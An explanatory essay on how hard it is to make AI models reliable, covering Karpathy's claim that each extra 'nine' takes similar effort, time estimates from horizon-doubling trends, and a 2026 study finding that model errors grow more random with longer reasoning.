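Engineers often count reliability in nines, with 90% as one nine, 99% as two and 99.9% as three. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He recalled a flawless ride in an early self-driving car in about 2014, and estimated that Tesla's system gained two or three nines over roughly five years. On this view, an impressive demonstration shows only the first nine, and most of the work is still to come.

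The same effort prevents fewer failures as reliability rises. In 1,000 jobs, going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures, and going from 99% to 99.9% prevents 9. Whether reaching 99.9% is worthwhile depends on how serious those 9 failures would be.

Karpathy's claim fits Ord's model well. For a task of fixed length, cutting a small failure rate tenfold requires a 50% horizon ten times as long, which is about 3.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each additional nine of reliability takes about a year. Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% takes 6.1 doublings, or 22 months. With the flatter curve that METR fitted for Opus 4.5, the same rise takes about 41 months, and each nine after that takes another 20 months. These estimates assume the trend continues and the curve keeps its shape, and they apply to tasks like METR's. So a task that works half the time today may not be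 dependable next year, even if new models come out every few months.

Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, it may well cost more than the one before, because AI companies have been spending more on computing every year.

Karpathy's rule rests mostly on one engineer's experience with self-driving cars, and progress on language models has been less regular. Some fixes remove most failures at once. On ARC-AGI-3, two harness settings cut the shortfall in GPT-6 Astra's score from 37% to under 2%, which is more than one nine. The rule seems more likely to hold once such obvious faults are gone and the remaining failures have many unrelated causes that people have to find and fix separately. Self-driving cars reached that stage years ago. The low scores on legal work suggest that contract drafting hasn't, so its first nine may come faster or slower than the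 rule implies.

### Do failures become more random?

A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to predict. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tests whether this happens as models grow and tasks get longer. The authors divide a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, such as always valuing a company by the mean when the bank uses the median. *Variance* is the part that changes from run to run. They call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*:

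incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

An incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means that its mistakes are entirely random.

The researchers measured how incoherent models' errors were on multiple-choice science questions, software tasks and questions about safety, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Errors were more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Hard questions usually need longer reasoning, which could explain some of this, but the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest, where they were sometimes less coherent.

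In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced both kinds of error, but they reduced bias faster, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This fits Princeton's finding that larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones.

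Incoherence can rise without reliability falling, because it measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the total error. Suppose bias contributes 0.30 to a model's error and variance contributes 0.10, so its incoherence is 25%. If a better model reduces each to 0.05, incoherence rises to 50%, even though total error has fallen by three-quarters and variance has halved.

Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several attempts reduced incoherence. So if stronger models fail mostly at random, voting should remove a larger share of their mistakes on questions with short answers. But averaging is often impossible on a long project, because the agent acts as it works. It may, for example, send an email before a second run could reveal that doing so was a mistake.
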